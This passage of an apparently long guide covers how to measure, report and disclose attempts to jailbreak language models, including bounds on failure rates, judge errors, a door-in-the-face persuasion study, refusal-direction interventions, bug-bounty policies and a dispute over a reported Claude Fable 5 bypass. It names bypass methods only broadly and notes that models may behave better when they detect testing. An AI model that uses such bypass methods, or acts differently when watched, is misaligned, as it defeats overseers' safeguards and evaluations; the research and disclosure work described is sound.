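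Model A in the invented study is the simplest case, since it refused each of the 400 requests all five times. The team only asked directly, but the same statistical analysis would apply to a more elaborate attempt.

### What 2,000 refusals show

Let $p$ be the share of similar requests to which model A would give at least one harmful completion in five tries. The 95% upper bound on $p$ comes from the same calculation as the one for mislabeled refusals, now with 400 requests and no failures:

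$$(1-p)^{400}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/400}\approx 0.0075$$

The results are therefore compatible with a model that fails on about 0.75% of requests, or one in 134. (Dividing 3 by the number of requests gives almost the same answer.)

If the team counted all 2,000 replies as independent, it would get an upper bound of 0.15%. That figure is wrong unless replies to the same request vary as much as replies to different requests, and they usually don't, because a model that fails on a request once is more likely to fail on it again. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points to a similar problem in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic collected five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had drawn a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt.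 The rate per reply would better describe what users receive, but nobody can calculate it because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. It did mention that one of the four prompts had worked in about half of its tries.

A standard correction replaces the number of replies, $n$, with a smaller effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of replies per request and $\rho$ is the correlation between replies to the same request. With $\rho=0.5$, model A's 2,000 replies are equivalent to about 667 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 0.45%. With $\rho=1$, they are equivalent to 400, and the bound is 0.75% again. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model where the correlation matters. Neither method helps much here, because all of model A's replies have the same label, so they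 contain no information about $\rho$. The team should report 0.75%, which is safe whatever the correlation.

Even that figure is too low if the 400 requests resemble each other. If they cover only 40 topics with ten wordings each, and the correlation within a topic is 0.1, they are equivalent to about 211 independent requests, and the bound rises to about 1.4%.

A rate of 0.75% sounds low, but attackers can keep asking. If someone makes 100 independent requests and tries each one five times, the chance of at least one success at that rate is

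$$1-(1-0.0075)^{100}\approx 0.53$$

The mistaken bound of 0.15% would have given 14%. Neither number is a prediction, since the true rate may be zero. The 53% figure is the chance at the highest rate the team can't rule out.

The calculation assumes that the judge missed nothing, that the developer hasn't changed the model since, and, most importantly, that the attacker's requests resemble the team's. Without that last assumption, the bound doesn't apply to attackers, because a model could fail on every request of a kind that the test set barely includes. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But those queries came from ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attackers' requests, so this assumption is the hardest of the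 three to check.

A clean result is also much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. If a model's failure rate could be either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result on 400 requests multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 7.5. If the rate could be either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result multiplies those odds by only 1.2. Kaur calculates that keeping the chance of a falsely clean result below 5% takes 299 requests if the true rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1%, and 29,956 if it is 0.01%.

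Some unsafe replies are rarer still. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a reply that appears once in a million tries. A team drawing ten replies per prompt will almost certainly never see it, but a model used by millions of people will eventually produce it. Researchers can learn about such failures before one occurs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how probable an unwanted reply is for each query, including queries where it hasn't appeared. They use the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times as many queries. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a lower bound on the chance that a given prompt produces a harmful reply. A lower bound above zero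 proves that the failure exists, whereas finding no harmful replies in a sample doesn't settle whether it does. Their method uses the model's internals, so an outside team could apply it to model B but not to model A.

### Five explanations for the same result

A model may refuse throughout a test because it is robust, but the same result can have at least four other explanations.

| Explanation | What happened | How to check |
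|---|---|---|
| Real robustness | The model recognized the harm and declined | Rule out the other four |
| Weak attempt | The team used too few tries or too little skill | Make the same attempt on a model known to fail |
| Request not understood | The model couldn't make sense of an unusual prompt | Put a harmless question in the same form and see whether the answer is correct |
| Judge's error | The judge labeled harmful completions as refusals | Have people read a random sample of the refusals |
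| Refusal of the form | The model objected to the odd wording, whatever it asked for | Put a harmless question in the same form and see whether the model refuses it |

The last explanation is easy to mistake for robustness. Maple and colleagues list several of these explanations for the three systems that did better under attack in the MLCommons benchmark. They note that a developer can train a model to recognize the signs of a jailbreak and reject even a harmless prompt that has them. Such a model resists the attacks it was trained on but may be no safer against an attack that looks different.

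Testing the attempt on a model known to fail gives what scientists call a positive control. Without one, readers can't judge how much a failed attempt is worth. Suppose an attempt succeeds against an unsafe model with probability $q_1$ and against an acceptably safe one with probability $q_0$. A single failure then multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

Kaur considers a skilled campaign with $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.1$. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed list of prompts aimed at a failure rate of 0.1% would need roughly 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much. But if $q_0$ is 0.85, because the campaign breaks nearly every model, a failure reduces the odds by only a third. So a high success rate on other models is not enough to make a null result informative. Kaur also warns that an expert who sends 100 messages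 in a campaign, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial rather than 100.

Model B is a partial positive control for the invented study. It gave 60 harmful completions and 40 mixed answers to the same 400 requests, so the requests were intelligible and the judge could recognize at least some failures. That makes model A's clean result more convincing, but it doesn't show that plain requests are a serious test of a well-defended model. Some models can detect when they are being tested, and if model A behaves better when it does, no control will reveal that.

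### How the judge and the number of tries change the result

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much a reported result can depend on how success is measured. They ran eight known attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and scored the replies with three automatic judges. The first checked for stock refusal phrases, the second was a trained classifier, and the third was a Qwen3 model that rated how specific and convincing each reply was. The table shows how many successes each judge found in 150 cases (50 requests to each of three models).

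| | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests translated into little-used languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| Requests framed as fiction | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| Unaltered requests | 19 | 2 | 12 |

A team that searched replies for refusal phrases would report that translating requests works 96% of the time, but the Qwen3 judge's ratings give a success rate of 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final replies to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those replies don't help with the request, even though they contain no refusal phrases.

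The second row matters more for null results. If the team had used only the trained classifier, it would have reported that the attack failed all 150 times, but another judge counted 56 successes. Nobody has compared either judge with human labels on these replies, so it isn't clear which is more accurate. Either way, zero successes from one unchecked judge is weak evidence that an attack failed.

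Judges that perform well overall still miss some harmful replies. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, a study of a small reasoning model, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) compared a safety classifier's labels with human labels on 50 replies. The classifier recognized 84% of the refusals and 88% of the replies that complied. If model A's judge also missed 12% of harmful replies, the upper bound for A would rise from 0.75% to about 0.85%. This small increase assumes that the judge's mistakes are random, so it would not account for a judge that always misses one kind of harmful completion.

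The number of tries can matter even more. When Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 once each, all three judges found no successes. When they sent each request 100 times at ordinary settings, the Qwen3 judge found at least one success for 25 of the 50. A low success rate per try can produce such a difference. If every request had a 0.7% chance of success per try, about half of them would succeed at least once in 100 tries, but a test that tried each of the 50 requests once would find no successes about 70% of the time.

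Some of the 25 may be false alarms, because a judge that sees more replies has more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 tries each, even if every reply were harmless. They also read the replies themselves and informally estimate the success rate at about 42%. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the study was not repeated, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to current models. Still, the comparison is a good reason to state the number of tries beside any null result.

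Researchers may also wrongly conclude that an attack hardly works if they give it too few tries. One attack succeeded on 64% of requests when it could use up to 25 replies per request, but on only 16% when the team cut the limit to five and ran fewer separate searches.

### From one attempt to a kind of attempt

Door-in-the-face is a persuasion technique in which someone makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. Refusing the first request makes people somewhat more likely to agree to the second. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested whether the same happens with nine commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The main experiment used 60 questions that each asked for one negative opinion about a class of real institutions. Jordan asked each model each question ten times directly and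 ten times after a more extreme version, which the model usually refused. Two judge models from other companies labeled the replies, and a reply counted as compliance only if both agreed.

| Compliance after the larger request | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rose | Opus 5: +36.5, Opus 4.5: +25.8, Sonnet 5: +16.7, Opus 4.8: +13.7 |
| Fell | Gemini 3.1 Pro: −23.0, Haiku 4.5: −16.0, GPT-5.6 Sol: −15.5 |
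| No clear change | GPT-5 mini: +5.2, Gemini 3 Flash: −2.2 |

The results are mixed, and a team that tested fewer models could easily have found no effect. Jordan would have concluded that the technique does nothing if the test had included only the last two models, while testing only the models in the second row would have made it look like a way to make models more cautious. The average gain across all nine models is about 4.6 points, which doesn't reflect any of the large effects.

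In a third condition, each model first answered an ordinary factual question on the same topic, and this alone made all of them less likely to answer the next question. If Jordan had used that condition as the baseline instead of the direct question, the conclusion would have changed for five of the nine models.

In a second experiment, Jordan tried the technique on 399 combinations of model and prompt, using prompts from public benchmarks that the model refused only some of the time. None of the six models became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance, which had risen most in the first experiment, fell by 13.3 points. Jordan attributes the difference mainly to the type of request. Most of the benchmark prompts were requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, while the 60 questions in the first experiment called only for an opinion.

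This result doesn't prove that the technique can't be used to get harmful help. Jordan used the 601 plainly harmful prompts only for an initial screening without the technique, so the second experiment covers only benign and controversial prompts. That experiment also had one reply per condition and as few as nine prompts for one model, which is too little data to rule out a modest gain.

Jordan plans to release the prompts, the label for every trial and the analysis code, and to withhold the models' replies to the harmful prompts. This follows the usual rule, and other scientists lose little because the main findings don't depend on those replies. The labels are especially useful because eight of the nine models have no fixed version that outsiders can request, so a later attempt to repeat the study may test different models under the same names.

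Yang, Meier and colleagues report a partial failure from a study of one reasoning model's internals. On 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused, its written reasoning partly counteracted a simple intervention on refusal that works well on ordinary chat models. This is useful because a team that tests only the simple intervention could overestimate how robust reasoning models are. But the result comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, so it supports a claim about this attempt and only a hypothesis about similar ones. The paper's impact statement lists no specific risks, which seems too brief for research that interferes with refusals, whether or not the interference works.

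### A small trial, carefully reported

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best model for reporting a null result, although the study didn't involve bypassing refusals. It tested whether language models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models without safety classifiers. The participants worked for eight weeks on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus, using harmless materials.

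The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show whether the models helped, hindered or made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

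Hong and colleagues say that the trial was too small. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, but hardly anyone succeeded in either group. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They then looked for smaller effects. They pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers label this analysis post hoc, meaning that they chose it after seeing the results. They also report that more people in the language-model group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked, although that group was no more likely to finish. In a study of refusals, the equivalent of this partial progress would be replies that came close to giving harmful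 help.

Several other choices make the result easier to trust. The team registered its main outcome before the trial and its statistical plan before learning which participants were in which group. It disclosed later changes, including a lower threshold for success on one task. It also listed the language models and the dates new ones became available, and warned readers not to use the result as an estimate of the worst case. An advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security approved publication after considering the risks. The team also disclosed that two funders each had a representative on that board. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell language models.

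The abstract is worded a little less carefully. It states that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures, but the interval reaches 2.62, so a substantial increase is still possible. It would be more accurate to say that the trial found no increase but couldn't rule out a large one. People who read only the abstract could be more reassured than the data justify.

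### The case for and against publishing null results

Failed experiments often stay unpublished. *Reproducibility* (2025) gives several reasons: journals reject them, they take time to write up, few people cite them, and funders prefer successes. Because AI researchers seldom publish failed experiments, people who work on governance get a limited view of what AI systems can't do.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes measuring the resulting distortion as the share of published hypotheses reported as successful minus the share that are true or hold up when retested. If 92% are reported as successful and 36% hold up, the gap is 56 percentage points.

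This can happen in refusal research without anyone behaving badly. If 20 teams independently test a jailbreak that doesn't work, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one team finds an effect is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. If only that team publishes, the literature contains one success and no failures. Developers may then spend time defending against an attack that doesn't work, and other teams may try to build on it.

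Publishing the other 19 results would correct the record and spare later teams the same work. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that leaving failures unpublished made sense while finding someone else's failed experiment was harder than repeating it, and that language models have changed this. Publishing probably does save work when experiments are expensive, but a jailbreak that takes ten minutes to test may still be quicker to retest than to look up in the literature.

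The main argument against publishing null results is that they can create false assurance. Model A's developer could quote "no harmful completions in 2,000 attempts" in an advertisement, and few customers would ask how many separate requests there were or how hard the team had tried. Developers also have the opposite incentive from academics, because a failed attack is good news for a developer. Statements such as Anthropic's that testers had found no universal jailbreak (one that works on a wide range of requests) are useful only with an account of the testing. In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

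Attackers can also use null results to decide which methods to skip. Suppose an attacker has 20 equally promising methods, of which one works. Trying them in random order takes 10.5 attempts on average, or 5.5 if published failures have ruled out ten of the others. How much this matters depends on the money and time each attempt takes, which may be a few cents for an automated prompt or weeks of work for a method that requires new training. Defenders can use the same information to stop working on attacks that fail, but an attack that fails today may work after the next update.

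The case for publishing failed attempts seems stronger for most studies. False assurance comes mainly from overstated claims, so better reporting reduces it, while withholding failed attempts makes bypasses look more successful in the literature than they are. How much a report helps attackers depends mostly on its detail. A team can name the broad category of attack it tried without publishing the exact prompts and settings, which keeps most of the scientific value. Stricter limits make sense when the attempt nearly worked and a single success could kill many people, because a precise account of the failure could give attackers most of what they need to succeed.

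### What a responsible report states

To judge a failed attempt, readers need to know how much effort the team made. The report should give the number of requests, tries per request and separate campaigns, as well as the hours of work and the experience and level of access of the people involved. Cost is also a useful measure. FAR.AI, for example, estimated what jailbreaking the strongest model on its leaderboard would probably cost.

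The team should name the exact version of the model and the dates of testing, because a developer can change a hosted model without notice. If no fixed version exists, the team should say so. It should also give the upper bound along with the count of zero, state the unit (requests or replies), and list the assumptions the bound depends on. Kaur recommends setting in advance the smallest effect worth detecting, so that a team can't decide afterward that whatever it missed was unimportant.

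The report should count near misses and describe how severe they were. Near misses include mixed answers, refusals that gave away more than they should have, and prompts on which a model came measurably closer to complying. Refusing 2,000 times with no near misses is a different result from nearly answering 50 times. The report shouldn't identify which prompts or versions of the attempt came closest to working, since that would show an attacker where to continue.

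For model A, the team could write:

> Between August 3 and 5, 2026, we sent 400 plain requests in English, five times each, to model A through its developer's public service, which does not offer fixed versions. The work took two people three days, and we used no jailbreaks. Two readers checked all 2,000 replies and found no harmful completions or mixed answers. In nine replies the model began to answer before it declined, but none of the nine gave any information that wasn't already in the prompt. If future requests resemble ours, the 95% upper bound on the share that would draw a harmful completion in five tries is 0.75%. The same requests drew 60 harmful completions from model B. We cannot tell whether model A or a filter refused, and we did not test how either responds to a determined attacker.

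A paper about a failed attack should not list ways to improve the attempt. Authors are used to ending with suggestions for future work, and reviewers often ask for them, but here they would be advice on how to make the attack succeed. The team can still describe the limits of its evidence. For example, it can write "We tested only plain requests" so that readers know how far the result extends. But ranking the changes that seemed most promising would let an attacker build on what the team learned.

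## Whom to tell before publication, and when

A team that gets past a model's refusals, or finds harmful requests that the model answers, has to decide whether to tell the developer before publishing. Software security has a standard procedure for this, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, and the two agree on a publication date. The maker tries to fix the flaw by then, and the published account tells users how to protect themselves.

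The waiting period gives defenders a head start. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 industry report, which found that attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. The deadline also matters, because a company that could postpone publication forever would have little reason to fix the flaw quickly. If no company is responsible for the software any more, the researcher can report the flaw to a computer emergency response team, which handles such reports.

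### Where refusals differ from software flaws

A software flaw usually affects only one product, but a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on several others. Telling only the first company leaves the others exposed, but telling all of them takes a lot of work. Lent and colleagues point out that researchers can automate an experiment on dozens of models but not the personal correspondence that disclosure requires.

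A fix also often makes a failure rarer without eliminating it, because developers can't make a model refuse reliably by correcting a few lines of code. They can retrain the model, which is expensive, or add a filter, which may miss variations of the same request and block harmless requests.

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so waiting for a fix protects fewer people. Lent and colleagues still recommend making a best effort to alert the developer or the platform that hosts the model. The developer can improve the next version, and companies that run the model for customers can add a filter. One of their suggestions is to open an issue on the hosting platform. Such issues are often public, so a team can use one to ask for a private contact but shouldn't describe the failure there.

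### When there is something to report

A team should report a finding to the developer if the developer could act on it and probably doesn't know about it already. Examples include a jailbreak that works on a current model, a plain request that repeatedly draws dangerous help, and a filter that seems not to be running.

Most of what a refusal study produces doesn't meet this test. Collections of refusals and failed bypass attempts give the developer nothing to fix. Refusal rates can wait until publication, even if they are unwelcome, and so can the results of trying a well-known method on a retired model. Single failures, such as a request that drew one mixed answer in five tries, are borderline cases. The team should repeat the request before writing to anyone, because a developer can do little with a failure that nobody can reproduce.

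### What researchers say they do

Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacks on language models and defenses against them. None of the papers reported coordinated disclosure, and 41 didn't discuss ethics at all. Many teams attacked models they had trained themselves, or old ones such as BERT, which partly explains the lack of reported disclosure, but papers on newer commercial models didn't report any either. The survey's search terms included "backdoor" and "inversion" but not "jailbreak", so it is better evidence about language-security research in general than about refusal studies.

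*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviews 54 papers that introduced AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Nine of the teams (17%) bypassed a model's safeguards to make their agent work, and none of the nine said it had told the model's provider. Yet the only team that found a new flaw in ordinary software did report it to the vendor. Three other teams contacted providers about dangerous abilities they had observed, but did not report a bypass. Happe and Cito suggest that researchers see a bypass as a byproduct of building the agent rather than a finding.

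Both surveys record only what papers state, so a team may have written to a company without mentioning it. Happe and Cito call the absence "a reporting gap, not an accusation". Nine papers are also very few. If they were a random sample of such work, as many as 28% of teams could be telling the provider, by the same calculation that gave the upper bound for model A. But readers can't credit a disclosure that the paper doesn't mention, and mentioning it takes one sentence.

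Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Four call for coordinated disclosure when it applies, and all six reserve the right to reject papers that break their ethics rules. These rules will have little effect if authors don't regard a bypassed refusal as a vulnerability, so Happe and Cito recommend that authors report both safeguard bypasses and ordinary software flaws to the provider.

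### What companies accept

A company may not want a team's report of a failure. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some common kinds of report.

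| Kind of report | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Smuggling instructions into a model's input (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues give the acceptance rate for jailbreaks as 27%, which is a share of the 11 policies that mention them, not of all AI companies. The three companies that explicitly accept such reports are about 1% of the sample, although some whose policies don't mention jailbreaks might also accept them. For harmful output, the paper gives 45% in one place and 42% in another, and the counts in the table support 45%. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, so they don't include programs that developers have opened since.

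Eight companies said they excluded AI flaws because the reports showed too little impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the behavior was hard to reproduce. OpenAI argued that such problems are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. According to Piao and colleagues, Google excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent entirely. Google's first reason fits a user who tricks a chatbot into saying something rude, but not one who gets help with a fraud, because the victims are outside the session.

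Eight companies, including OpenAI, accepted, through a separate form or email address, reports of AI problems that their reward programs excluded. Researchers who report this way may have less legal protection. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI had a safe-harbor clause, in which the company promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. But the clause may not cover types of testing that the same policy excludes.

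### The dispute over confidentiality

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers still have no good way to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, an AI safety research nonprofit, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which produced the leaderboard of jailbreak costs. They say OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a clear way to report jailbreaks. Both companies pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement.

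The agreements are broad. Anthropic's forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's terms state that "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." The word "findings" is the most worrying for a research team because, read literally, it could cover a refusal rate as well as a harmful completion. A team that submitted its results might therefore need OpenAI's permission to publish its own paper. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

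Researchers can also struggle to get an answer from a company. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried Google's in-product reporting tools, which let users flag a bad reply but not describe the method that produced it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest, without direct evidence, that companies may ignore reports because a written record of a known risk could be used against them in court.

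Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower confidentiality agreements that would cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers inform governments and other affected developers and publish a high-level account after a fix or a set period. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company at once and publish how long fixes take. Their model is CERT/CC, a coordination center that has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

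Developers have a good reason for secrecy before a fix, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept, because anyone who reads about a working jailbreak can use it. The reason is weaker after a fix but still applies, since the fix may miss a variation and the same prompt may work on another company's model or on an open-weight model that nobody can update. These are reasons to keep the exact prompts and outputs confidential, as the proposal does. They don't justify hiding that a failure occurred, how serious it was or how long it lasted.

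The set period is the riskiest part of the proposal. If it ends without a fix and the failure concerns mass-casualty weapons, even a general description could help a capable attacker find the failure. An extension makes sense in that case, provided that someone other than the developer decides on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in the outcome, since both test models for jailbreaks and would benefit from a system that pays and credits such work. But anyone can check their complaint about the agreements against the published terms.

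Google has defended its exclusion of jailbreaks by saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 offers some evidence for each side.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and, for selected cybersecurity partners, Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), government agencies, private organizations and its own staff had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic added that narrower jailbreaks affect every safeguard in the industry and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

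Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, were testing the new model that same week. The researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon shared its report with the administration on Thursday, June 11. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, says it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether Amazon gave Anthropic a fair chance to respond before going to the administration.

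At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, including its own employees'. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

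Anthropic and the government immediately disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details, that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official said that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that the company had at first dismissed the finding and declined to act. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

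Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had advised the government, to review Amazon's report. Kahn reports that she concluded the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders, who need the same help as attackers. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that other models could already do similar work.

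Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the company's own comparison, weaker models including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which the company had blocked as a safety margin around the dangerous tasks.

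Anthropic trained a new filter anyway. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Mythos 5 had already returned for a group of approved US organizations.

### Disputed severity and narrow findings

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a safeguard failed with how much the failure helped an attacker. Amazon's report showed that a safeguard had failed. Anthropic's comparison suggested that an attacker gained little from the failure, which doesn't contradict Amazon's finding. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that Anthropic drafted afterward puts the attacker's gain first, but an official deciding whether to trust the safeguards might reasonably care more about the failure.

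The comparison also covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which Anthropic described as minor and relatively simple. Even if weak models can find easy vulnerabilities, that doesn't show whether the same technique would have made Fable 5 find a difficult one. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities, and Kahn's account of Moussouris's review matches this, but Anthropic gives no results for harder code.

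Readers can also easily read too much into a narrow finding. Amazon's result doesn't contradict the claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak, because the reported technique concerned only one kind of task. That claim didn't mean the safeguards would stop every request.

The new filter partly supports both Google's critics, since Anthropic blocked most uses of a specific technique in under three weeks, and Google and Moussouris, since the fix was incomplete and made the model less useful. If a filter misses 1% of tries and the tries are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. Anthropic says the few replies that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

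Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in showing that the finding was minor. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* gives the same figures but cites Anthropic's post. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but CAISI has not published the results, which makes this weaker evidence. Moussouris gave an outside opinion, but at Anthropic's request. The officials who disagreed spoke anonymously and mostly about the company's attitude, so they have given the public no comparable technical account.

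A research team can avoid some of this trouble by including a baseline comparison in its report to the developer. If Amazon's report had listed which weaker models could do the same tasks, both sides could have started from the same facts. A team that thinks a government should know about a failure should send the government and the developer the same written evidence at the same time. Otherwise the developer may have to answer an accusation it hasn't seen in full.

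The episode did improve reporting. Fortune (2026) describes plans for a common severity score and a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. Anthropic also opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a finding there without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing and doesn't cover weapons, which remain under the stricter program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference in terms to outside pressure on Anthropic, since the risk from weapons is no smaller.

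### Decisions for the invented study

The team can settle most cases by working through these questions in order:

1. Did the model fail in a way that others can reproduce?
2. Who could reduce the harm: the developer, companies that run the model, or nobody?
3. Do the same requests work on other models?
4. Can the team report the failure without giving up the right to publish?
5. How much would a delay protect people?

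Model A refused all 2,000 times, so the team can stop at the first question in the sequence. It may still want to send the developer a draft, because it can't tell whether the model or a filter refused, and the developer might tell them which. It doesn't need to delay the paper for a reply, and it shouldn't sign a confidentiality agreement just to report refusals.

Model B gave 60 harmful completions and 40 mixed answers. The team should first rerun the requests behind them to find out which ones repeatedly produce such replies. It can then privately send B's developer those requests, the sampling settings, the number of failures per request and examples of the replies. It should also try the same requests on a few hosted models. If one of them answers, the team should send a separate report to its developer, who can still fix that failure for every user at once.

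The notice period depends on the subject. Two weeks' notice, as in the MLCommons benchmark, is enough for everyday scams, since anyone can download B and get similar replies. For requests about weapons, the 60 to 90 days that Lent and colleagues recommend would give companies that run B time to add filters. The exact weapons requests should stay private even after that, because downloaded copies of B will still answer them. The team should count the days back from the first public version, which may be a preprint.

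Researchers should also write to the developer before submitting the paper. Lent and colleagues describe the dilemma of a reviewer who works for the affected company and learns of a serious flaw from a confidential manuscript. Researchers can spare the reviewer this dilemma by reporting the flaw to the developer first.

Suppose instead that model A had answered a dangerous request repeatedly. Its developer could fix that for everyone, so delaying publication would protect many more people than it would for B. The team should look for a reporting channel that allows publication. If the only one requires a confidentiality agreement, the team should ask, before signing, for written permission to publish the rates and a general description. If the developer refuses or doesn't answer, the team can take the report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. Once the developer announces a fix, the team should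 rerun the request and some similar harmless ones, so that it can report how well the fix works and whether the model now refuses more harmless requests.

Whatever the team decides, the paper should include it. For model B, it could write:

> On August 10, 2026, we sent model B's developer the requests that failed repeatedly, with examples of the replies. The developer confirmed the failures on August 21 and plans to address them in its next release. We agreed not to publish before October 9. Existing copies of the model remain affected, so we don't identify the requests.
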